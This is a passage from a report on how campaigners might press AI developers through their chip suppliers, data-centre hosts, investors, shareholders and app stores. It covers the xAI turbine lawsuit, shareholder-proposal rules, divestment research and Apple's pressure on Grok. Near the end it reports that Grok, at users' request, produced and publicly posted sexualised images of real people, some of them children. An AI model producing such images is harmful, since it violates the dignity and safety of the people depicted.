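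Companies still resist pressure to give up sales. Lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped to reverse a ban on chip sales to China in 2025, according to Observer. Customers with headquarters in China brought Nvidia $7.9 billion, about 8% of its revenue, in the three months to July 2026. If Nvidia will lobby a president over business of that size, a nonprofit that asks it to give up a similar amount voluntarily should expect a refusal.

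Chips also get past export controls. The US Commerce Department has investigated Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer in Singapore, over possible chip smuggling. A private campaign would have no customs officers to help it detect such sales.

So far the controls have dealt with which countries may have the chips. A government could in principle add safety terms to the same licences, but persuading it to would be lobbying rather than a partner campaign.

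### Why a building is easier to stop than a chip

A data centre needs permission from local officials who answer to the people living near it. In New Brunswick, New Jersey, more than 300 people came to a council meeting, and the council voted unanimously to block a small data centre and restore plans for a park. Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026) reports that the vote came less than two weeks after the project became public.

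Amazon, a much larger company, also backed down in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has more data centres than almost anywhere else. It had paid $427 million for a former university campus there. After residents objected and county officials disputed what the zoning allowed, Amazon agreed in October 2026 never to build data centres on the site. It will also give the county 25 acres and $5 million for housing, according to Freedom Bunker's *Data Center Alley Goes Dark* (2026), which relays Washington Post reporting.

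Most of the organisers are residents and environmental groups. One organiser, Saul Levin, a former campaigns director of the Green New Deal Network, a climate coalition, started an online group chat for people fighting data centres. *Climate activists take on a new foe* (Yoder, 2026) lists their worries as water, electricity bills and the power of big technology companies. Critics in the energy industry say national environmental funders pay for some of the supposedly local groups.

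More than 100 groups in 15 countries took part in protests across Europe called Stop Dirty Data Centres on 6 and 7 November 2026. Infobae describes marches in Dublin and Helsinki, tours of London's data centres and poetry readings. The campaign wants local, national and European authorities to pause large projects until they have dealt with the social and environmental costs. On the first day, a separate Dutch group, Geef Tegengas, broke into a Microsoft building site in Amsterdam, where some protesters climbed a crane and others clashed with police. Press reports often confuse the two, but Geef Tegengas was not a recognised member of the campaign.

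These protests are only loosely related to partner campaigns. They are aimed at officials more than companies, and their demands are about the data centre itself. Many of the protesters would be satisfied with a cleaner, quieter one, whatever AI the developer trained there.

### The moratoria

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ruled out a pause on new data centres in May 2026 but ordered one in July. Her executive order puts a one-year halt on state permits for data centres that draw 50 megawatts or more. It exempts projects that already have permits (Dent, 2026, *New York enacts first US ban on data center construction*). Hochul then made the pause central to her re-election campaign, and an August poll found that voters favoured the pause two to one.

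WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026) reports that the trade group Tech:NYC, whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, preferred the governor's version to a stricter bill that New York's legislature had passed in June. A pause that exempts approved projects does little harm to a developer with approved sites, and may even slow down its competitors.

Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, stopped approving new grid connections in August while officials audited the proposed projects, and later suspended new permits. The Democrat who won the November election there has promised a full moratorium. The winners in Ohio and Georgia also promised pauses, according to UA.News' *Winners of US gubernatorial elections promise to limit data centers*. Maine's governor vetoed a moratorium that the legislature had passed.

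More than 300 cities, towns and counties have their own bans or pauses on data centres. Some acted before anybody had proposed a project. Independence County in Arkansas, for example, banned data centres until 2031 because of its limited water supply, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026).

Local bans can be vulnerable to lawsuits. Hill County in Texas imposed a one-year ban in rural areas but withdrew it after a builder sued. TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* suggests that such lawsuits may be less likely to succeed against statewide pauses, because many of them depend on how much authority local officials have.

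Governments imposed all these pauses. Organised opposition clearly made the pauses more attractive to politicians, but so did high electricity bills and an election year.

### How many projects opponents have stopped

Published totals differ widely, partly because each organisation counts something different.

The highest figure comes from Heatmap, a climate news company, whose *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) counts investments that builders cancelled after sustained local opposition. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, also includes delays. Its *Q1 2026* covers the first three months of the year, and Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) gives the project's count for the next three, although the headline leaves out the delays. Johnson's *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (2026)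 reports a narrower list from Relae, a climate-services company.

| Who counts | Period in 2026 | Result | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | January to September | At least $260bn | Cancelled projects |
| Data Center Watch | January to March | 75 projects, about $130bn | Blocked or delayed projects |
| Data Center Watch | April to June | 45 projects, $68bn | Blocked or delayed projects |
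| Relae | July to September | 16 projects, up from 7 a year earlier | Projects stopped by community opposition |

Heatmap puts data centre cancellations from July to September at about $130 billion. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) gives $64 billion for the same quarter. Johnson's total of $271 million since 2024 should almost certainly be in billions, because Amazon's land in Loudoun alone cost more than $271 million.

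Heatmap's $260 billion is the most useful figure because it is recent and leaves out projects that were only delayed, but it is still uncertain. Heatmap thinks it is too low, since only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. It could also be too high, because a builder may announce a project that it would never have finished, or try several towns for a single data centre. Heatmap and Data Center Watch also sell detailed versions of their data to clients, who have more reason to buy if local opposition looks like a serious business risk.

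### What the industry offers

The industry's best argument is the tax revenue. Loudoun County's roughly 233 data-centre buildings brought in about $1.2 billion in property tax in the 2026 fiscal year, about 39% of the county's budget. Without that revenue, the county would have to raise other taxes or cut services. Amazon says it has invested more than $63 billion there since 2011.

Companies also offer to pay for the power infrastructure they need. Meta has an agreement with the utility Entergy Louisiana for seven gigawatts for one site, and Entergy forecasts that Meta's payments will save its other customers $20 billion over 20 years.

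Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally favours technology companies, told Higgins that data centre moratoriums will send investment and jobs overseas (*In New York, a data center moratorium sparks questions*).

The investment figures can overstate how much is spent locally, though. Bank of America's researchers estimate that a data centre costs $49 million per megawatt on average and that computing equipment accounts for 78% of it. Most of that equipment comes from factories elsewhere, so a "$10 billion data centre" might involve a little over $2 billion of building, cooling and electrical work. Construction employs many people for a few years, but running the centre employs far fewer, partly because staff can do much of the work remotely.

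### xAI's turbines near Memphis

The longest-running fight over a developer's own site is in Memphis, Tennessee, where xAI built its Colossus data centres. xAI could not wait for enough grid power, so it brought in gas turbines. It ran as many as 35 at the first site, and the NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, said they lacked permits. xAI later removed 20 and obtained permits for the other 15, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*.

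For Colossus 2, xAI put the turbines on flatbed trailers about a mile away across the state line, in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator said it understood such turbines to be mobile and temporary, and so exempt from permits. xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech installed at least 27 between August and December, with a combined capacity of at least 495 megawatts. Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit* notes that in January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency took the opposite view of such turbines.

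The site depends on outside suppliers. Nvidia supplies the chips, and xAI plans to install about 860,000 of one model there. Solaris Energy Infrastructure, a Texas company, rents out turbines and formed a joint venture with xAI in 2025. xAI's parent, SpaceX, has begun making turbine blades itself to speed up the supply of generators.

On 14 April 2026, the NAACP sued xAI and MZX Tech, but not their suppliers, under the Clean Air Act, which lets private citizens enforce pollution rules in court. In its complaint, the NAACP estimates that the turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, but its lawyers have elsewhere given a figure of more than 5,000. No court has tested either estimate. Neighbours have brought a separate proposed class action over the plant's noise, and xAI and SpaceX have asked a judge to dismiss several of its claims, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX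 Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*.

In June the Justice Department joined the pollution case on xAI's side. It argued that the Pentagon relies on a version of xAI's Grok model and that only the federal government should decide whether such a suit goes ahead. Judge Debra Brown rejected that argument on 19 October. On 30 October she refused xAI's request to dismiss the case, ruling that the turbines are not mobile sources and that the NAACP may sue. She has not decided whether xAI broke the law or whether to order the turbines off while the case continues.

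An appeal could undo these rulings. By 30 November the government had asked for permission to appeal against the October decision (Setty, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*, 2026). The law firm Arnold & Porter expects the outcome to matter for other data centres too (*Court Rejects Government's Power To Dismiss Citizen Suits*, 2026).

The plant grew during the lawsuit, and by July xAI had 59 turbines there, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. In August the company said it would replace the unpermitted turbines with a larger, permitted power plant. TecnoAndroid's *SpaceXAI, la causa NAACP sulle turbine a gas va avanti* reports that 69 temporary turbines are to be removed by July 2027 and that the new plant will produce 1.2 gigawatts.

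The removals at the first site and the deadline at the second are gains for people who live nearby, if xAI keeps its promise. The lawsuit was probably only part of the reason for the deadline, because Mississippi had approved 41 turbines for the permanent plant in March, a month before the NAACP sued. The opponents have not reduced the computing power, and the new plant will have more than twice the capacity cited in the original complaint.

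### Whether delay changes a developer or moves a building

The Memphis dispute did not concern how xAI tests Grok or what it does when a test goes badly, and no change to either has followed. This is unsurprising, because the NAACP asked for permits and cleaner air. Where opponents elsewhere have won concessions, these have also matched their demands, such as land for housing or a company paying for its own power lines.

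The simplest test of displacement is whether total construction has fallen, and it hasn't yet. UA.News reports that the property firm CBRE counted 7,481 megawatts under construction in North America's eight largest markets in the first half of 2026, nearly 25% more than a year earlier. But builders had probably won approval for most of that work before the recent wave of cancellations, so the figure is weak evidence of how opposition in 2026 will affect construction.

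A rough calculation suggests the effect could become large. At Bank of America's average cost, the $260 billion of projects Heatmap counted would have provided about 5,300 megawatts, or roughly 70% of the capacity CBRE counted. Developers will lose some months if most of those projects move to places more willing to host them, but computing capacity will be noticeably scarcer for a few years if half are never built. Sid Jha, who runs the climate-risk company Arbol, expects the projects to move to states with looser rules, and the pauses in New York and Texas will test his prediction.

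A shortage of computing power wouldn't by itself make developers more careful. It would mainly hurt those that still need to rent capacity and help those that already have it. A developer that runs short might run fewer safety tests as easily as it might train a smaller model. It may also turn to gas turbines, as xAI did. Campaigners who simply want AI development to slow down may still find fights over data centre sites worth joining, but those who want a particular safety practice need somebody to ask for it.

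A town council is poorly placed to make AI safety tests a condition of a building permit. Its powers mostly concern land, noise and water, and a builder could sue if it refused a permit over a missing test. The builder may also be a landlord with no say over its tenant's models. States have more leverage because the tax breaks they give data centres are optional. A campaign could ask a state to limit those breaks to sites whose tenants follow their own published safety frameworks, though this too would be lobbying.

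Opponents can more easily ask who the tenant will be. Without the tenant's name, they can't tell which AI developer a delay would affect. Builders often make local officials sign confidentiality agreements, though some states have begun to restrict these agreements.

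## Investors, lenders and shareholders

Lenders usually know which developer will occupy a new data centre, even when local opponents don't, because the tenant's rent will repay the loan. Investors and lenders can ask about the tenant before they provide any money, when they have the most leverage.

### What each kind of financier can do

| Financier | What it can do | When it has the most leverage |
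|---|---|---|
| Venture fund | Negotiate terms, take a board seat, raise concerns in private | Before it invests |
| Strategic investor, such as Amazon or Microsoft | The same, and set terms in its cloud or chip contracts | Before it invests or signs a contract |
| Public shareholder | Vote, file proposals, question directors, sell | At the annual meeting, if no founder controls the votes |
| Underwriter, a bank that sells new shares to investors | Turn down the work, insist on fuller disclosure | Before the share sale |
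| Lender | Refuse, charge more, attach conditions | Before it lends, or when the loan needs renewing |

Investors and lenders don't necessarily want a developer to be more careful. Some of Anthropic's investors, for instance, wanted it to ease its dispute with the Pentagon.

Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley led the banks that sold Anthropic's shares, for a total fee of $550 million, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). A bank that refused the work on principle would have lost its part of the fee to a competitor, so asking an underwriter for better disclosure is more realistic than asking it to refuse. Investors can sue underwriters over a misleading prospectus, and a bank's main defence is that it investigated properly. Documented evidence of a missing risk therefore gives the bank its own reason to ask questions. Zvi complained that Anthropic's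 prospectus mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger, and campaigners could have taken that complaint to the banks before the sale.

Campaigners may get another chance with Anthropic's lenders. The company's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said he hopes to reach investment grade and would like to borrow in future.

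### How a shareholder proposal works

A shareholder proposal is a motion that investors put to a vote at a listed company's annual meeting. In the United States, federal Rule 14a-8 requires the company to include eligible proposals in its voting materials, so a small investor doesn't have to pay to reach every other shareholder.

1. The investor buys shares and holds them. A holding worth $25,000 qualifies after one year, $15,000 after two and $2,000 after three.
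2. The investor sends the company a proposal of up to 500 words, usually months before the meeting. Most proposals request a report, because state law generally leaves the running of the business to the board.
3. The company prints the proposal, negotiates or tries to exclude it. Investors often withdraw a proposal in return for a promise, and this may achieve more than a vote.
4. If the proposal goes ahead, the board publishes its recommendation and both sides lobby the large funds.
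5. Shareholders vote. The result is normally advisory, so the board may ignore even a majority.
6. The investor can try again if enough people voted in favour. The usual minimum is 5% after one vote on the subject in the past five years, 15% after two and 25% after three or more.

The first and last steps, filing a proposal and refiling it, favour patient campaigners. Somebody who already owns $2,000 of Microsoft stock can force the company to respond in writing, and a proposal that loses badly can still be filed again the next year.

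### The rules in December 2026

Rule 14a-8, which governs shareholder proposals, is still in force, but SEC staff have stopped judging whether companies may exclude proposals under it, and the SEC has proposed to rescind it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *In A Historic Change, SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8* (2026) lists 13 grounds for excluding a proposal. Companies relying on one of them used to ask SEC staff for a "no-action letter", an assurance that the staff would not object. A&O Shearman's *Filling The Void* (2026) reports that the staff stopped giving substantive answers in November 2025. The National Law Review's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Shareholder Proposal Rule and Modernize Proxy Solicitation* (2026) reports that in August 2026 they said they would stop answering at all. A company must still notify the SEC and justify the exclusion, but an investor who disagrees may have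 to go to court.

Microsoft had already left a shareholder proposal out of its 2025 meeting without the SEC's agreement. John Chevedden, an investor who files many such proposals, had asked for an independent chair. Grogan-Fenn (2025) reports in *Shareholder Setback* that Microsoft said the proposal arrived late, while Chevedden insisted it was on time and urged shareholders to vote against the director he held responsible.

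On 16 September 2026, the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8 entirely. In *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), the agency argues that the rule exceeds its legal authority and that state law and each company's own documents should decide the matter. Public comments closed on 20 November. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, in *SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8 And Streamline Proxy Solicitation Procedural Requirements* (2026), thinks approval likely because Republicans appointed all the current commissioners, but it also expects opponents to consider suing. On 1 December, McRitchie published talking points in *Lobby Day* (2026) for investors asking Congress to oppose the change.

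If the SEC rescinds the federal shareholder proposal rule, campaigners could still present a proposal at many meetings but would generally have to pay for their own voting materials. Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026) explains that when shareholders send in a voting card that doesn't list the proposal, the company could cast their votes on it as management prefers, unless the shareholders tick a box to prevent this. The SEC also plans to abolish the public notices that investors file to argue for a proposal.

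Companies can voluntarily keep following the current shareholder proposal rules. Microsoft agreed to keep the current ownership thresholds for another year at the request of Paul Chesser of the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, according to CNA's *Microsoft to keep shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (2026). Campaigners could ask Amazon and Nvidia for the same promise. It would cost the companies little and might even save them money, since commenters quoted in *SEC Told Axing Proposal Rule Could Spur Shareholder Suits* (Corso, 2026) warned that companies could face more lawsuits without the rule.

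### How AI proposals have fared

Campaigners' best recent result at a big cloud company came at Microsoft's December 2025 shareholder meeting, where over 26% of votes supported a request for a report on the company's human rights checks. The report would assess whether customers, including armies, misuse Microsoft's AI and cloud services.

A Catholic order, the Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, has filed the proposal again with 55 other shareholders, and Microsoft's shareholders are due to vote on 8 December 2026. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) puts the filers' combined holding at more than $300 million, almost four times the previous year's. That is less than 0.03% of a company worth over $1 trillion, so most of the 26% came from investors who had not filed the proposal. According to *Microsoft Aktie* (2026), the board opposes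 this proposal and the three others on the ballot, which cover climate reporting, data operations in conflict regions and splitting the jobs of chair and chief executive.

Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which held about $50 billion of Microsoft stock, said before the company's 2025 meeting that it would vote against the board's recommendation and support a related proposal on countries with poor human rights records. Persuading one fund of that size gains a campaign far more votes than recruiting another fifty small filers.

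Six months after the 2025 vote, Microsoft promised better human rights checks before it signs national-security contracts. The vote may have helped, but the Guardian's investigation into Unit 8200 had already given Microsoft a strong reason to make that promise.

Results at other companies are hard to compare because founders control some of those companies. The table includes earlier votes from 2024, when AI proposals first appeared on several of these companies' ballots.

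| Company | Request | Votes in favour | Votes the founders control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Report on human rights checks (2025) | Over 26% | No controlling founder |
| Alphabet | Report on AI-generated misinformation (2024) | About 18% | About 51% |
| Meta | Report on AI-generated misinformation (2024) | About 17% | About 61% |
| Amazon | New board committee on AI (2024) | About 10% | No controlling founder |

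If the founders vote against a proposal, the most it can win is whatever remains, which is about 49% at Alphabet and 39% at Meta. The support among everyone else is therefore:

outside support = votes in favour ÷ (100% − founders' share)

By this formula, the Meta proposal won over 40% of the outside vote and the Alphabet proposal more than a third. Both figures are slightly low, because some outside shareholders don't vote. Both proposals did much better among outside investors than in the official results, but neither could have passed.

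Amazon has no controlling founder, so founder control doesn't explain the result there. What the proposal asked for may have mattered more, because many large funds will support a request for information but not one that tells a board how to organise itself. At Apple, which also has no controlling founder, a request for a report on its use of AI won about 37% of the vote in 2024. Jensen Huang held less than 4% of Nvidia's stock, so outside investors could pass a proposal there too.

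Directors who control the vote can ignore shareholders' warnings for a long time. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, Meta spent years resisting shareholders who raised child safety at its annual meetings, then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about it. The shareholders had identified a real financial risk, but their votes did not make Meta address it.

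### What an Anthropic shareholder can change

Anthropic's new public shareholders have very little say. They own Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Founder LLC, whose members are the seven co-founders, owns a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, however many new shares Anthropic issues. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* says these matters include shareholder proposals and the election of some directors.

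Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven founders can decide how the Class F share votes. If no four agree, the vote generally follows the split among Class A holders, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Outside investors could decide the result only in that case.

The founders also own ordinary shares, which give each of them another 1.6% of the total vote, or about 11% together, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If they all vote the same way, they control roughly 61%, and a proposal they oppose can't win more than about 39%, similar to the limit at Meta.

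The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects four of the company's seven directors through a separate Class T share. Shareholders elect the other three, so the founders can decide those seats. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust can't dismiss CEO Dario Amodei directly and would have to appoint directors willing to do so.

The trust's independence in a serious conflict is less clear. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by people who helped design the trust, describes a safeguard that let a large enough majority of stockholders override the trustees. AI Lab Watch complained in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that Anthropic had not published the details. Zvi reads the 2026 prospectus as now letting the founders and employees together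 overrule the trust. Employees have a special class of share that carries votes only on limited matters, so on those matters Anthropic's staff could matter more to a campaigner than its public shareholders.

A new shareholder will also have to wait to file a proposal. Someone who bought $25,000 of stock on the first day of trading would reach the one-year minimum on 19 November 2027, probably in time for the 2028 meeting, though the rule may no longer exist by then.

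Shareholders can also sue. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Delaware law lets shareholders take directors to court for failing to do this, and at a listed company a group holding $2 million of stock can bring the case. The same law protects directors who make an informed decision without a conflict of interest, so a shareholder who simply disagreed with a safety decision would probably lose.

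The founders' control can end. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, Anthropic takes back the Class F share after another 450 days. Class A holders would then decide ordinary votes. But once the founders' special stock is gone, the board will also divide into three groups with three-year terms, so shareholders could replace only about a third of the directors they elect in any one year.

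Amazon's and Google's non-voting shares in Anthropic turn into ordinary Class A shares when an unrelated buyer acquires them. If campaigners persuaded Amazon to sell, Amazon would lose its financial interest in Anthropic's growth and the buyer would gain votes, but Amazon's contract with Anthropic for computing capacity would continue. Amazon may not be free to sell yet, because holders of more than 0.5% agreed to keep at least some of their stock for up to a year after the listing, according to The Tech Portal.

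### What investors can change at OpenAI

OpenAI has no public shareholders yet, and its investors don't choose its board. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation received about 26% of the new company and the power to appoint and remove its directors. Microsoft's stake of about 27% doesn't give it control.

OpenAI also committed to the attorneys general of California and Delaware that, on safety questions, its directors must consider the company's mission and disregard investors' returns. An investor who asked for a safety measure could cite that commitment, but only the attorneys general could enforce it.

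These terms may not last. Fortune (2026) quotes one observer who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to change the agreement because it was hurting the share price. Campaigners who want to keep the commitments should watch for such a request before the planned 2027 listing, though asking the attorneys general to refuse it would be lobbying rather than a campaign aimed at a corporate partner.

### Campaigns aimed at financiers

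Advocates have put less pressure on AI's private financiers than on its cloud providers. In 2023, Amnesty International USA and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre published *Silicon Shadows*, which criticised venture funds for backing generative AI companies without adequate human rights checks. No major fund appears to have responded by making its investment conditional on a developer's safety practices. Venture funds have few public customers to offend, and they compete for popular deals, so founders can choose investors who set fewer conditions.

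Pension funds and asset managers are easier to reach because they manage money for the public. In October 2024 the Norwegian asset manager Storebrand sold about $24 million of shares in Palantir, an American data-analysis company, because of Palantir's work for Israel. Palantir's share price more than tripled in the following year. In 2026 a Catholic congregation that had kept its Palantir shares filed a shareholder proposal for a human rights assessment. Investor Advocates for Social Justice say 56% of investors outside the company's leadership supported it. Storebrand could no longer vote on such a proposal because it had sold its shares. Even with that support, outside investors did not control Palantir, because its founders' special shares carry nearly half the votes.

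No sustained campaign over AI safety appears to have targeted the banks that sold Anthropic's shares or those that lend for data centres. For example, three banks and Blackstone funded the $63 billion company that leases Broadcom equipment to Anthropic. Campaigners would have needed to approach them before October 2026, when the parties announced the deal.

The campaign against Huntingdon Life Sciences put much heavier pressure on a company's financiers. Some of its activists used threats and violence, and banks, brokers and an insurer stopped doing business with Huntingdon in the early 2000s. An American investment bank then refinanced Huntingdon's debt, and the British government arranged for the Bank of England to handle the company's accounts. Huntingdon survived even though most commercial lenders were afraid to deal with it. A government that considers AI a strategic industry might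 well help a developer in the same way.

### Whether selling shares works

Divestment means selling an investment in a company, or refusing to buy one, because of what the company does. Supporters hope this will raise the company's cost of capital, which is the return it has to offer investors. If capital costs more, some projects stop being worthwhile.

Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen tested this idea in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, first circulated in 2021. When some investors refuse a stock, others have to hold more of it, and they want a higher return for the extra risk. In the paper's model, the size of that increase depends on how much money the refusing investors have, how much of the market they avoid, and how closely the avoided shares move with the rest. If the two groups of shares move closely together, other investors can easily swap one for the other and need little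 extra return.

In the model, the amount of money in social funds at the time raised the cost of capital by less than half a basis point, or 0.005 percentage points. Half a basis point on the $107.3 billion that Anthropic raised through its listing and private share sale would be about $5 million a year. To raise the cost of capital by a full percentage point, social investors would need more than 80% of all investable wealth. Berk and van Binsbergen also examined companies that joined or left a well-known social index and could not detect an effect on their cost of capital.

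Samuel Hartzmark and Kelly Shue found a different problem in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*. They sorted large American companies by greenhouse-gas emissions per dollar of revenue, called the top fifth "brown" and the bottom fifth "green", and measured how emissions changed when each group's cost of capital changed. Cheaper capital hardly reduced the green companies' emissions, which were already low, but brown companies became dirtier when capital became more expensive. One explanation is that a company short of cash keeps its old, polluting equipment and postpones investing in cleaner methods.

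Whether the same would happen in AI depends on what a developer does when money is short. It might cut safety testing, which brings in no immediate revenue, the equivalent of keeping the old factory. But much of the danger that campaigners worry about comes from new and larger models, which are expensive, so a shortage of money could also delay them. The emissions study can't show which effect would be larger.

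Defenders of divestment reply that raising the cost of capital was never its main aim. In *Stranded assets and the fossil fuel divestment campaign* (2013), Atif Ansar, Ben Caldecott and James Tilbury accept that the direct financial effect is small, but argue that stigma can do more harm. A stigmatised company may struggle to recruit staff or win contracts, and politicians find it easier to regulate. Restrictive laws followed almost all the earlier campaigns they reviewed, including those over tobacco and South Africa. Divestment may not have caused those laws, though, because public anger tends to produce both.

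Another reply is that concerned investors should keep their shares and vote. *Exit versus Voice* (2022), a theoretical paper by Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, compares selling with voting. When a concerned investor sells, somebody who cares only about profit can buy the shares and undo much of the effect. An investor who votes for a costly improvement pays only a small part of the cost, proportional to their stake, so even those who care only slightly about the harm may vote for it. If most shareholders care at least that much, the improvement passes.

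The argument holds only if a majority of investors can decide the outcome. They can at Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, but not at Anthropic, Alphabet or Meta. Investors are therefore more likely to win a vote at a partner without a controlling founder than at most listed developers.

Investors may also change a company's practices through private conversations, without winning a majority vote. In *Active Ownership* (2015), Elroy Dimson, Oğuzhan Karakaş and Xi Li studied 2,152 attempts by one large investor to improve environmental, social or governance practices at 613 American companies between 1999 and 2009, and counted 18% as successful. That rate is encouraging for a method that takes few resources, but the investor chose which companies to approach, and many of its requests were easier to grant than a limit on AI training would be.

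Refusing to invest is even less effective because investors want to put so much money into AI. Anthropic originally planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78, then sold about 980 million at $83. The extra shares raised nearly $13 billion, so a pension fund that refused to buy $1 billion of stock would hardly have affected the sale. The analytics firm Intropic estimates that index funds, which buy whatever their index contains, may take up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of 2026. A pension fund that invests through one of these will own Anthropic shares unless it asks for a different index.

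Anthropic also depends less on its next investor than one would expect from its contracts. Its cash and short-term investments at the end of September, plus the roughly $105 billion that the November sales raised before fees, come to more than three times what it owes in the year to September 2027.

Its commitments rise steeply after that, however, and investors can change their minds. Potential buyers had talked of a $2 trillion valuation in early October, but a month later some were considering $1.1 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq index had fallen more than 11% since early October. If money becomes scarce, a lender that asks for an independent safety audit before renewing a loan could have much more leverage than any shareholder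 has now. This would affect developers that own profitable businesses, such as Google and Meta, far less than those that depend on outside money.

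## App stores and brand partners

An app store can reconsider an app every time the developer submits an update, whereas a lender has little leverage once it has paid out the money. In January 2026, Apple rejected two updates to xAI's chatbot, Grok, and threatened to remove the app unless xAI did more to stop users from making sexual images of real people. Few other cases show a partner making a developer change a product.

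### Why app stores have leverage

Nearly all the world's smartphones use an operating system from Apple or Google. In most countries iPhone users can install apps only from Apple's App Store, and most Android users outside China rely on Google Play. A developer removed from one of these stores can't replace it with another of similar size.

A store can act within days, and it has milder options than removal. Apple (2021) told a US senator that it reviewed more than 100,000 submissions a week and rejected about 40% of them, mostly for faults such as crashing. About 80% of the rejected apps won approval after their developers made the required changes. A demand for a safety fix can go through the same procedure, which developers already know.

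Both companies also publish their rules. Two months before the Grok campaign began, Apple's *App Review Guidelines* (2025) already had sections on objectionable content and user-generated content, so campaigners didn't need a new rule.

The money at stake is small for the stores. They typically keep 15% to 30% of what an app earns, according to the feminist advocacy group UltraViolet (2026). *Dangerous by Design*, an April 2026 investigation by the Tech Transparency Project, identified "nudify" apps, which use AI to undress people in photos. Those apps had earned about $122 million in their lifetimes across both stores. Even a 30% share of that would be about $37 million, less than Apple sells in an average hour.

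How much a developer has to lose depends on its customers. ChatGPT and Grok have large consumer audiences, while Anthropic sells mainly to businesses. If campaigners asked Google to act against Gemini, Google would be judging its own app, so only Apple could put outside pressure on Google.

### What holds the stores back

Google and Apple both have a commercial interest in Grok's competitors, since Google makes Gemini and Apple has built ChatGPT into Siri. The Indian Express' *Apple threatened to kick Musk’s Grok AI chatbot off App Store* reports that Elon Musk, who controls xAI, had threatened to sue Apple for favouring OpenAI in its store. His companies sued Apple and OpenAI in August 2025. If Apple had removed Grok five months later, it would have given Musk's lawyers a new argument.

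But competition law also gives Apple a reason to act. Apple has argued in court that its control of the App Store keeps users safe, and three senators warned in their letter about Grok that inaction would undermine this argument. Part of the pressure on Apple was therefore the risk of a weaker defence in lawsuits worth far more than its commission on Grok.

Politics also affects Apple and Google. Senator Ron Wyden's office pointed out in *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X* that the companies had quickly removed apps for reporting the movements of immigration officers after the Department of Homeland Security pressured them. Musk was a major donor to President Trump's 2024 campaign, so removing his apps carried a political risk.

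Removing X, Musk's social network, would also have brought accusations of censorship. Grok is built into X, but most X users go there for news, argument and gossip, and a ban would have affected all of them.

A determined user can also get around a removal. Grok and X both work in a web browser, and Android phones can install apps from outside the store. In the European Union, iPhone users can get apps from other marketplaces, according to Apple's *App Review Guidelines*. Removal doesn't delete the app from phones that already have it. The developer mainly loses new users and the ability to update its app, which hurts a company trying to catch up with ChatGPT more than one that already has all the users it wants.

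### The Grok campaign

In August 2025 xAI launched a "spicy" mode for making sexual images and videos. Around the end of the year, users of X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. Most of the people pictured were women, but some were children.

Three estimates of the scale circulated widely. Two came from Copyleaks, a content-analysis firm, and Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher. The third, from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, covers 11 days, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy group.

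| Who estimated | What they counted | Estimate | Images per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyleaks | Nonconsensual sexualised images | About one a minute | 60 |
| Genevieve Oh | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images, over 24 hours | About 6,700 an hour | 6,700 |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Sexualised images, over 11 days | About 3 million, including 23,000 of children | About 11,400 |

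The highest rate is nearly 190 times the lowest. Much of the gap probably comes from the definitions, since a sexually suggestive image doesn't always show a real person who objected to it. Campaigners who quote one of these numbers should also quote its definition. In *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, UltraViolet's campaign director, Sherman (2026), writes of 3.5 million people, but the estimates above count images, and one person may appear in many.

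Governments acted before the advocates did. India sent X a formal notice on 2 January, and X removed 3,500 pieces of content and blocked 600 accounts. Officials in Britain, Malaysia and Indonesia also objected.

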